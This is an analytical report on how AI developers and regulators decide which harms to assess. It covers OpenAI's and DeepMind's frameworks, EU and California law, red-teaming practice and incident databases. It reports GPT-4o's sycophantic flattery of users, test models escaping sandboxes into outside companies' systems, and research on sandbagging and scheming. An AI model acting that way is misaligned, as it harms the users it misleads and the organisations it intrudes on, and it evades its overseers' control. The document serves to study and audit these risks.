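OpenAI currently tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each, it writes a threat model, which an internal group of company leaders approves, and sets thresholds called High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology, for example, if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Testers check for this at five stages, from the first idea to the release of the biological agent. If a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI's policy is not to release it without adequate safeguards. Capabilities outside the three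 categories don't go through this process.

Dependence on a companion chatbot would probably fail the last criterion, because it develops over months and the company could change the product in response. That is a sensible reason to treat it differently from an engineered virus, if someone monitors for dependence.

Whether a risk can be measured depends partly on how much research already exists. OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological weapons in 2025, saying that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, but did not argue that a nuclear weapon would do too little damage to track.

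OpenAI moved these weapons to a new list of research categories, which are risks it develops threat models and tests for but does not yet track. The other four categories are long-range autonomy, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging, in which a model performs differently on tests than it would in real use. A poorly understood risk on the list can later become a tracked one.

The 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework included a process for identifying unknown categories of catastrophic risk. The 2025 version relies on a "holistic risk assessment" and on reviews of the categories, held periodically or when significant new information emerges. This may work just as well, but it gives outsiders less to check. Reviewers gave every developer low marks on identifying new kinds of risk.

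### Persuasion leaves the list and partly returns

The 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as a risk category, and OpenAI rated several models on it. In 2025 the company stopped tracking persuasion and did not make it a research category. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* describes the revision as a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

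OpenAI says that persuasion risks don't fit its criteria, particularly its definition of severe harm, and that many of these risks need solutions from society as a whole. The company still bans the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigates influence operations, and supports state bills on tracing the origin of AI-generated content.

Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the new version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for its clearer categories and its attention to autonomous replication, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, voiced concerns. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had downgraded or excluded key risk areas and warned that the framework's own list of changes was incomplete.

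OpenAI is partly right that tests before release are a poor defence against political manipulation. Testers can measure how well a model argues, but an influence campaign also depends on fake accounts, timing and a target audience, which investigators can see only once the campaign is under way. OpenAI's argument about severity is weaker, because the experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed put false or misleading information among the five most severe risks. Google DeepMind also implicitly disagreed when it added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025.

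OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI's newer document sets three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, loss of control and CBRN weapons, with examples of what a model can do at each tier, but sets none for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Its examples of manipulation are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns aimed at public opinion, so a chatbot that manipulates one lonely user might not count. Legal requirements seem to have led OpenAI to list manipulation as a risk again, but so far without a threshold that could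 delay a release.

### The 2026 rewrite

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. One of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Another, Astra, seemed close to the framework's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the framework dated from 2023. OpenAI said the new measures were part of a broader tightening of standards, not only a reaction to the breach.

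The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework did not specify safeguards for Critical models, the highest level on its scale. If a model reached that level, staff were to halt further development until OpenAI had specified them, and the company expected to update the framework before that happened. OpenAI was still working on the update when *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

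Most of the changes OpenAI has described concern when and where it monitors for danger. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff had concentrated their monitoring on models in use inside the company and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, and for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model.

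OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It says OpenAI is working on a framework to codify the practice. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, covers research, internal use and public release in turn.

OpenAI has therefore widened its scope to earlier stages of a model's life. The August announcement adds no new kind of harm to that scope, and the company still seems to use the April 2025 criteria to decide which harms it tracks.

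### What Google DeepMind sets aside

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). They have in mind a system at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They divide the ways it could cause harm into four areas:

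| Area | What happens | Treatment in the paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the AI to cause harm | Covered |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend | Covered |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without realising it | Set aside |
| Structural risks | People, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it | Set aside |

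Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well for AI as for people. Their example of a mistake is an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Safety engineering has made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, although they acknowledge that this is partly because only very great harm counts as severe.

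The comparison with people may be too optimistic, since human operators make different mistakes while copies of one model may all make the same one. Suppose three grids each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that all three fail in the same year is 1 in a million. If the grids share a model and every failure comes from the same flaw, the chance is 1 in 100. Shah and colleagues do recommend staged deployment to address mistakes, which could reveal the flaw before all three grids depended on the model.

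The paper excludes structural risks because they often need individual solutions, including new norms or institutions that a developer can't easily provide. That is a good reason for someone else to handle these risks, but it doesn't show that they are small. The paper also defers goal drift and new risks from superintelligence. It covers only severe harm because nobody can wait for harm on that scale to happen before deciding how to prevent it.

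The paper makes clear what it leaves out and why, and Shah and colleagues state that its four risk areas are not exhaustive. Gradual dependence on a chatbot could fall outside all four. It isn't misuse, because the user intends no harm, and it may not be misalignment, because the model may not know it is causing harm. The definition of a mistake covers only a short sequence of outputs, and the risk isn't structural if changing one product would prevent it.

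### Fundamental rights in the EU Code of Practice

Under the EU's AI Act, systemic risks include serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code of Practice, which gives developers a way to show that they comply, names only four risks that signatories must always assess, and discrimination is not among them.

People argued over this list throughout the drafting. The first draft, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination. In the third, in March 2025, the drafters moved risks to fundamental rights to a list that was optional for developers to consider. Civil society groups objected, as did members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act and thought a code should not narrow what legislators had agreed. As a compromise, the final version, published in July 2025, requires developers to look for other systemic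 risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but largely lets them judge whether they have found any.

One argument for the shorter list is that discrimination often occurs when somebody uses AI for a particular purpose, such as hiring, and other parts of the AI Act regulate those uses. The developer of the underlying model may never see a job application. But if the model rates people with certain names as less competent, that bias could carry over into many of the products built on it.

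OpenAI's governance framework describes a broad process for identifying systemic risks, with advice from academics, industry groups and governments. Developers must look beyond the four categories that the code requires, but OpenAI's public list so far includes only those four.

### From safety to security in the UK

In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. In its announcement, the government emphasised risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government also announced a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse of AI, such as its use in fraud and child sexual abuse.

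The new scope gave the institute a stated reason to study fraud, even though many frauds would never meet a threshold based on deaths. But it also left discrimination by a bank's software further outside the institute's remit than before.

The new name may have changed little day to day, because much of the institute's work already concerned weapons and cyberattacks. Later in 2025, its researchers also published a large study of how chatbots change people's political views, a subject largely outside conventional security. Comparing the institute's tests and staffing before and after the announcement would better measure the change.

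### Fifty people in a single incident

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

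OpenAI summarises the Act's first threshold as more than 50 fatalities, leaving out serious injuries, which the Act also counts. An incident that killed 40 people and seriously injured another 20 would meet the Act's threshold but not the one in OpenAI's summary.

To see what the words "single incident" do, let dᵢ be the number of people who die in incident i. Leaving injuries aside, the deaths in incidents above the threshold are:

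D = Σ dᵢ, added up only over incidents where dᵢ > 50

Suppose 100 million people use an AI product and 1 in 100,000 of them dies because of it in a given year, for a total of 1,000 deaths. The table assumes that every incident meets the Act's other conditions, so only its size matters.

| How the 1,000 deaths occur | Deaths above the threshold | Deaths outside it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 incidents with 100 deaths each | 1,000 | 0 |
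| 1 incident with 60 deaths and 940 with 1 each | 60 | 940 |
| 20 incidents with 50 deaths each | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 incidents with 1 death each | 0 | 1,000 |

The same thing happens with money. If a million people each lose $5,000 in separate frauds, the total is $5 billion, but no single fraud comes close to $1 billion.

Lawyers might dispute what counts as one incident. If a faulty update caused all 1,000 deaths, a prosecutor could argue that the update was the incident. The Act also requires developers to report certain "critical safety incidents," including a loss of control that causes even one death or injury, so the state would still learn of some smaller events.

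OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a much higher threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, but its definition of severe harm doesn't require them to occur in a single incident. So the 1,000 separate deaths could count towards it after a few years. They would probably still not meet the criterion that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable.

Legislators have reasons to write laws around single incidents. Investigators can trace the cause of one explosion more easily than the cause of 1,000 scattered deaths, and other laws can cover the scattered deaths. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year, nearly all of them in crashes that kill one person or a few, and road safety agencies count those deaths without having to classify any crash as a catastrophe. SB 53 leaves a serious gap only where no other agency counts the deaths, which is more likely for a new kind of chatbot than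 for cars.

### The people who build the tests

Even a detailed policy leaves many choices to the people who write the prompts. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues suggest that red teaming tends to cover risks that are easy to measure, matter for regulatory compliance or have caused public controversy. This claim comes from their review of earlier research rather than their 22 interviews, but some of the interviews fit it. One interviewee assessed whether models met the requirements of the EU's AI Act, and another took up the subject after Reddit users posted ChatGPT's detailed answers about robbery. A third mostly used prompts about illegal acts, which seemed "most important and most straightforward", and gave less weight to fake news about celebrities.

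Reusing old material probably had more influence on what they tested. Ten of the 22 used existing datasets and often inherited the definitions of harm in them. One chose a dataset because relevant earlier papers had used it, which allowed a fair comparison. This is the kind of path dependence Eden describes, because each paper that uses the old categories gives the next researcher another reason to keep them.

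Interviewees who built their own datasets usually took their categories from a published taxonomy. One group wrote prompts about social stigmas and kept only those that seemed reasonable to the researchers and to people living in the US. Another interviewee considered a dataset representative because it had examples from every category in its taxonomy, but any harm missing from the taxonomy would also have been missing from the dataset.

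That last interviewee also used two automated filters. The first picked out suspicious prompts from conversation records, and the second kept those that had led to harmful answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 harmful conversations concern familiar harms and 100 concern dependence, and that each filter recognises 80% of the familiar cases but only 5% of the dependence cases. If the filters err independently, about 576 familiar cases pass both (900 × 0.8 × 0.8), but on average fewer than one dependence case does (100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25). A researcher who looked only at the filtered set would conclude that dependence hardly ever occurs.

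Some interviewees worked more openly. One collected real conversations and then grouped them into six kinds of risk. This can reveal harms nobody expected, but the result depends on the researcher's judgement. Another fixed 22 categories in advance, which is more systematic but can miss unexpected harms.

None of the 22 participants in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study had worked with experts outside computer science on red teaming, although one remarked that only professionals could judge whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate. Only three of the 16 industry practitioners invited agreed to take part, so the sample is mostly academic and offers little evidence about the teams inside large AI companies.

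De Miguel Velazquez (2025), in *Beyond Templates*, proposes a study of where scoping choices come from but reports no results. While teaching AI ethics at a prominent AI organisation, De Miguel Velazquez noticed that some practitioners worried mainly about artificial general intelligence and competition with China, while others worried about bias and overreliance. Their arguments often resembled opposing stories in the media. The study would use a survey and interviews to examine how personal experience, employers and the media influence what practitioners regard as harm.

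De Miguel Velazquez cites an earlier finding that 69% of real-world AI harms occur in interactions between people and AI, and a separate estimate that under 10% of safety evaluations address such harms. These figures suggest a gap but don't show its size, because one is a share of harms and the other is a share of evaluations, and a single good evaluation might cover many of the harms.

The planned interviews also may not establish causes. People don't always know what has influenced them, and De Miguel Velazquez expects to recruit partly through personal networks, whose members may think alike. To supplement the interviews, researchers could give randomly chosen practitioners different news stories and compare the harms they list.

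### Is a narrow scope justified?

Developers and legislators have good reasons to keep their lists of harms short. Some harms are so severe that waiting to learn from the first case would be unacceptable, and a long list could draw staff away from work on those harms. If a useful evaluation takes two people, a team of ten can carry out five. Spread over 20 harms, the team would have half a person for each and might evaluate none of them well.

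Legal clarity matters too, because it is much easier for a developer to tell whether a scenario would harm more than 50 people than whether a model's effect on public debate has become unlawful. If nobody can measure whether a model has reached a threshold, a company under commercial pressure can decide that it hasn't.

These arguments support a short list of risks but don't settle which risks should be on it. Severity alone would not narrow the list much, because the experts in Saeri and colleagues' study saw a real chance of catastrophe in most of the risks they rated. Developers therefore need another criterion, and measurability is an obvious one.

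Choosing which harms to assess by how measurable they are favours harms people already understand. Testers can check whether a model helps with a known pathogen because biologists know the steps involved in making one, but nobody has a comparable list of steps by which a chatbot weakens a teenager's friendships. A company that funds research only on what it can measure will get better at measuring those harms and no better at measuring the rest. The neglect of fire damage in US war plans followed the same pattern.

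OpenAI's research categories are a good partial answer, because the company has committed to work on risks that it can't yet measure well. But all five are close to subjects that OpenAI already worried about. Four concern models that act on their own, mislead testers or defeat safeguards, and the fifth is nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI also studies emotional well-being, but outside this framework, so no result would automatically delay a release.

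Measurability doesn't explain every scoping choice, though. OpenAI dropped persuasion as a category after it had already rated models on it. Loss of control is on the EU's list and in OpenAI's governance framework, although nobody measures it well. OpenAI describes its tiers for loss of control as exploratory, except those on self-improvement. Influential researchers have warned for years about losing control of AI. A poorly understood harm can evidently be included if enough of the people who influence the rules already worry about it.

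## Harms that appeared outside the tested scope

Some harms enter an assessment only after they have happened. Sycophancy was one of them. OpenAI's staff had discussed it for some time before April 2025, when the company released a version of GPT-4o that flattered and agreed with users far too readily.

### A chatbot that agreed too much

OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o on 24 and 25 April that made ChatGPT more likely to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI adjusted the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

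OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that the company ran on updates like this one.

| Check | What it examined | Result for this update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers about suicide and health | No test for sycophancy |
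| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Whether replies seemed helpful and respectful | Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI traces the fault to several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It probably weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The user trial relied partly on the same kind of ratings that the model had been trained to earn.

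Suppose a chatbot harms one user in 1,000 by agreeing with them. In a trial with 10,000 users, it would harm ten, and they may well give it a thumbs-up. Among 500 million users, the same rate would mean 500,000 people harmed. These figures are invented because OpenAI gives no count of people harmed.

The expert testers came closest to catching the sycophancy. They were experienced model designers, but nobody had told them to look for it, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. That fits Dewey's idea that people sense something is wrong before they can name it. OpenAI's managers then chose good numbers over the testers' vague unease, which the company later called the wrong decision.

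OpenAI's release tests omitted sycophancy without acknowledgement, although the company's published guidance on model behaviour already discouraged it. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the release process. A psychologist among the testers might have named the problem sooner, but would still have needed the power to delay the launch.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a release even when staff can't measure them exactly. In October 2025 it said it would also add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. The company explained that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. A scope that suited the product's users in 2024 could therefore have become too narrow without anyone changing it.

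### When the test does the damage

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped an isolated environment during internal cybersecurity tests and entered the systems of Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, in which its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). According to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), Google reported a similar case in September.

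Developers run such tests to learn what a model can do and which safeguards it will need, so they switch off some of the protections that customers' versions have. OpenAI never meant to release the research model mainly responsible for its incident, so a check scheduled for public release might never have applied to that model.

OpenAI's monitoring did not cover these evaluations. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. One internal team had seen early signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant those signs were. Better communication might also have prevented the intrusion.

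Anthropic writes that a test environment containing only fictional targets can seem low-risk. A misunderstanding with the partner that supplied the environment left the models with internet access that neither company knew about. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access and had set no limits on where they could look. It thinks a clear list of the systems in and out of scope would probably have kept the models off the internet.

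The three incidents came from six runs, about one in every 23,500 runs. A reviewer who read 520 runs chosen at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of the six. None of the affected organisations had contacted Anthropic, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusion.

Both companies had listed the harm but scored it too low. OpenAI had built and tested an isolated environment, so its staff had clearly considered escape, but they underestimated how likely it was. Anthropic's evaluators also meant to keep their models offline, but they trusted an arrangement that nobody had checked carefully enough. The low scores then helped justify the limited monitoring.

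The two companies describe the cause differently. OpenAI calls its models' actions misaligned, while Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure and found no sign of a model pursuing its own goal. An analyst who accepts both descriptions would put similar intrusions in different harm categories.

### Does the EU's research exemption apply?

The EU's AI Act explicitly excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model is placed on the market or put into service. According to a recital, the exclusion is meant to support innovation and respect the freedom of science. The exclusion also appears in *Scope and objectives*, a European Commission guide to the Act.

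Lawyers disagree about what this means for a test that damages someone else's systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews interview with Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry. Scannell said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that treating an escaped agent as "put into service" would be a stretch. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, also thinks the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules.

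The Commission told Soares that developers of advanced models must manage systemic risks from the start of a large training run until the model is retired. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing but can if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this kind of escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

Apollo Research argues that the Act can also apply once a company deploys a system internally. That argument would cover a model that staff use for their daily work. It may not cover these incidents, because a cybersecurity evaluation of an experimental model looks much more like testing than deployment.

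Scannell's reading fits the wording better, because the exemption depends on what the developer was doing and not on who got hurt. The Commission's reading makes more sense as policy, because the model reached Hugging Face's systems, and the fact that it was unreleased made the company's customers no safer. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher quoted by Soares, sees no clear consensus. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers to its questions, and formal investigations could begin that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

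The Act explicitly excludes testing, and the legislators gave a reason for this, but they don't seem to have considered that a test could harm people outside it. Scannell says the law "never envisaged" agents escaping during testing. When legislators openly exclude an activity, they can also exclude a harm that none of them had in mind.

### Risk lists compared with recorded incidents

Single episodes can't show which harms assessors usually miss. To look for a pattern, *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers and researchers describe with the harms that have occurred. The developers' risks come from model cards, the documents that accompany models on Hugging Face. The researchers' risks come from an early version of MIT's repository, which listed 967 risks from 43 frameworks. The harms come from the AI Incident Database, which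 had 869 incidents from 4,406 media reports in January 2025.

Rao and colleagues sorted all three sources into the repository's seven domains, using a language model for the model cards and incidents. Bias and toxicity account for 44% of the risks that developers mention and 27% of incidents. Technical failures and limitations account for 37% and 24%. The other five domains look quite different:

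| Domain | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15% of incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers tend to overlook malicious use and misinformation, and suggest that these harms depend on human behaviour that is hard to predict.

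The evidence against developers is stronger, but it comes from a small and repetitive set of documents. Of 461,181 model cards, only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no real content. Most were blank templates. The remaining 9,668 cards, or 2% of the total, contained 37,401 mentions of risk. Removing copied text and near-duplicates leaves 3,588 mentions, so much of what appears to be the view of developers in general may come from a few popular cards.

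The cards and the incidents also concern different products. Language models make up 62% of the models in the catalogue of risks, while systems that generate video, voice or images now account for about half of reported incidents, according to MIT. The developer of a text classifier has little reason to warn about deepfake scams. But even for one text-to-video model, the only risk listed in the catalogue is that it "outputs realistic faces", which gives readers little information about fraud.

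For researchers, the gap on malicious use is five percentage points, and some of that may come from differences in labelling. People labelled the repository's risks, while a language model labelled the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tested the model on the repository, it labelled 32 of the 967 risks as malicious use where people had chosen another category. A similar tendency on the incidents could explain up to about three of the five points. Rao and colleagues say many of these 32 labels were not really mistakes, because the categories overlap.

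Most model cards therefore omit fraud, along with nearly every other harm, with no mention of the omission. Researchers had listed fraud and, at most, somewhat underweighted it.

The 69% figure for harms in interactions between people and AI comes from an earlier study of the AI Incident Database. Its framework has two other layers, one for a system's technical capabilities and one for its effects on society. Three of the study's authors also worked on the proposal by De Miguel Velazquez, the work of Rao and colleagues, or both. All three works rely on the same database, so they don't independently confirm one another. The database also overrepresents the interaction layer, because journalists can report on a person whom a chatbot misled, but a weak laboratory result is seldom news and a slow change in society doesn't happen on a particular date.

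The accompanying figure of under 10% for safety evaluations is even less certain, because De Miguel Velazquez gives it for 2024 but cites a 2023 paper.

### Who gets into the incident records

An incident enters a database only if somebody notices the harm, connects it with AI and makes it public. For any harm category:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × chance that an incident is recorded

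The figures from Rao and colleagues include about 7.5 times as many incidents of fraud and manipulation as of overreliance and loss of agency (15% against 2%). It is quite possible that the two are equally common and that a fraud is 7.5 times as likely to reach the database. A fraud victim has lost money and has a reason to call the police, while someone who gradually stops seeing friends may not think of it as an incident at all.

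Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) note in *From Incidents to Insights* that the database's entries come from news reports collected by hand, which critics think limits what can be learned about implementation failures. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), which analyzed 202 privacy and ethical incidents, found that AI developers and users report too little. Even hospitals with formal reporting systems recorded only about 6% of adverse events in a comparison that Shebl and colleagues cited.

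The records probably favour English-language news too, because a volunteer is much more likely to submit an article from a large American newspaper than a report from a Yoruba radio station. If so, an assessor who chooses test languages by counting incidents will keep testing in English.

Assessments can also miss harms related to age. In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue that developers evaluate AI as if every user were a typical adult. They blame this partly on internal red teams made up mostly of adult technical professionals, who test for failures they can imagine. Their cases include a voice assistant that told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug, and an insurer accused of using predictive software to deny care to elderly patients. These patients may get a refusal letter that doesn't mention an algorithm, so they would have no reason to report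 an AI incident.

Williams and Scurrell collected examples but did not compare teams with and without specialists in child development or ageing, so their explanation is untested. They cite a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US drug regulator have a plan for monitoring after release. Without such monitoring, harm to a small group of patients could easily look like ordinary illness.

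Trends in incident counts are also hard to interpret. Williams and Scurrell cite counts of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and call them severe underestimates. The rise could come from more harm, more use of AI or more journalists covering the subject. MIT finds that fraud and manipulation made up a growing share of incidents each year from 2021 to 2025. This is better evidence that the mix of incidents is changing, although reporters may have become more interested in deepfakes.

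Nearly all the incidents MIT assessed happened after a system's release. An assessor who relied on such records before July 2026 would have seen little reason to worry about the testing stage. But Anthropic's incidents went back to April, and the company found them only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

### A catastrophe that has not happened yet

Incident records are most useful for correcting estimates of common harms. They contain no example of an AI catastrophe that killed a million people, but an assessor can infer very little from that about how likely one is.

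The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The chance of seeing no such catastrophe in that time is 78.5% if they are right, and 99% if the true risk is only 1%. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely would therefore still give the experts' estimate a probability of about 44% after five years without a catastrophe.

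Ranking harms by past incidents would also have put loss of control near the bottom. In the data snapshot that Rao and colleagues used, AI systems pursuing their own goals account for less than 1% of incidents, though 48% of the repository's sources discuss the risk. About eighteen months after the snapshot, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and entered another company's systems.

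OpenAI describes that episode as a "warning shot". Near misses like this can show how a larger accident could happen, as the stuck valve at Davis-Besse did before Three Mile Island. They are weaker evidence of how likely that accident is, because nobody knows how many near misses go unnoticed or how often one would lead to a catastrophe.

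## Ways to audit what an AI evaluation leaves out

Incident records can reveal a harm that an evaluation left out only after it has hurt someone. Evaluators can use several methods to find omissions earlier, but most of the evidence for these methods comes from other fields or from a single trial.

### A written scope statement

The cheapest method is a page at the front of an evaluation that states what the evaluators examined and what they left out. It should give:

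- the exact system they tested, including its tools, memory and filters
- the users, languages and length of use that the tests represent
- the harm categories they tested
- each category they considered and excluded, with the reason and the name of anyone else who covers it
- the evaluators' professions, and who chose the scope
- the date or event that will reopen the scope

The professions belong there because a reader who learns that five security engineers wrote the list can guess where to look for gaps.

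*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends reading AI evaluations as scientists read papers, by asking what was measured and which claims the measurement supports. A scope statement makes both questions easier to answer. For example, Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. To interpret that claim, a reader needs to know which tests were used.

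Parts of such a statement already appear in published work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on considerations outside the scope of its misalignment assessment. It also presents the adequacy of its threat modelling as a numbered claim, which gives critics something specific to dispute. Three staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed that assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They begin by stating that they worked only from the report, that their review is relatively lightweight, and that Anthropic could veto or redact it. They add that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. These disclosures help readers quickly decide how much weight to give the review.

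Writing the page of excluded harms might take a day. It needs to name each harm separately. A vague entry such as "other risks" probably helps very little, since readers of the shortened fault trees greatly underestimated the share of "all other problems." The page can't include a harm that nobody has thought of.

### Separate lists and their overlap

To find harms that the evaluators never considered, a developer can give two teams with different training the same short description of the product and ask them to list hazards without talking to each other. The description should not include a diagram or a set of categories, because both teams could inherit its gaps, as the two warfarin teams did. Someone who doesn't know which team wrote each entry then matches the lists.

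The main benefit is finding the hazards that only one team listed. The overlap between the two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both teams missed, through a method called capture-recapture. Ecologists use it to estimate animal populations. For example, they mark and release some fish, then catch a second batch and check what share of it is marked.

Let the first team list n₁ hazards and the second n₂, with m on both lists, and let N be the unknown total. If the teams work independently and every hazard is equally easy to spot, the first team should have found about the same share of all hazards as of the second team's list:

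n₁ / N ≈ m / n₂, so N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

| First list | Second list | Shared | Estimated total | Found by either team | Estimated missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 30 | 12 | 100 | 58 | 42 |
| 40 | 30 | 25 | 48 | 45 | 3 |

Two teams with the same training could produce the second, better-looking result while missing more than half of the hazards. Suppose there are 100 hazards, and people in the teams' profession can recognise only 48 of them. If one team lists 40 of the 48 and the other independently lists 30, their lists will share about 25 (40 × 30 / 48). The formula then correctly estimates the number of hazards that people in the profession can recognise, which is 48. It leaves out the other 52, and recruiting more people from the same profession would not add them.

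Teams with different training will still tend to list the same obvious hazards, which also makes the estimate too low. Suppose 20 of the 100 hazards are so obvious that both teams list them. Of the remaining 80, the first team finds 20 and the second finds 10. By chance, they would have an average of 2.5 of these in common, which gives about 22.5 shared entries and an estimate of only 53 hazards.

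The estimate can be too high if each team keeps to its own speciality. The weapons and psychology lists for the companion chatbot shared no entries, so the formula would divide by zero. Both teams therefore need to answer the same broad question, such as who could be harmed and how.

Software engineers began using capture-recapture in the early 1990s to estimate how many faults inspectors had missed in design documents. They can check their estimates more easily than AI evaluators can, because many missed faults turn up later in testing. In 2000, Lionel Briand and colleagues compared such estimates with the actual number of defects in inspected documents. With too few inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. Briand and colleagues recommended a version that allows for some defects being easier to find than others.

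Like a software company with two inspectors, an AI developer with two teams should keep looking if the estimate is high, but should not stop just because it is low. The estimate also depends on how strictly someone matches the entries. In the first row of the table, 10 matches would give an estimated total of 120, and 14 would give 86.

The cost is modest. Together, the two warfarin teams spent 40 hours of staff time on their lists.

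### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Six outside reviewers examined the argument, each working about one day a week for three months, and published their findings in April 2026 (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*).

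Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts, so that the reviewers would not influence one another. The team then worked out what the case was meant to cover and drew its own model of the system. To test whether DeepMind's threat model was complete, the team also developed its own risk pathways, the routes by which an AI model inside the company could cause severe harm.

| Scope question | What the reviewers found |
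| --- | --- |
| How bad is "severe" harm? | The safety case gives no definition |
| Which causes does it cover? | DeepMind's risk categories leave out misuse combined with misalignment, and it is unclear whether mistakes count |
| What is the system? | It is unclear whether the claim covers only the model or also its tools, memory and safeguards |
| Where will people use it? | "Internal deployment" could mean Google DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees |
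| How long does the claim hold? | It extends to immediate successors within four months, with no measurable sign that would end it earlier |

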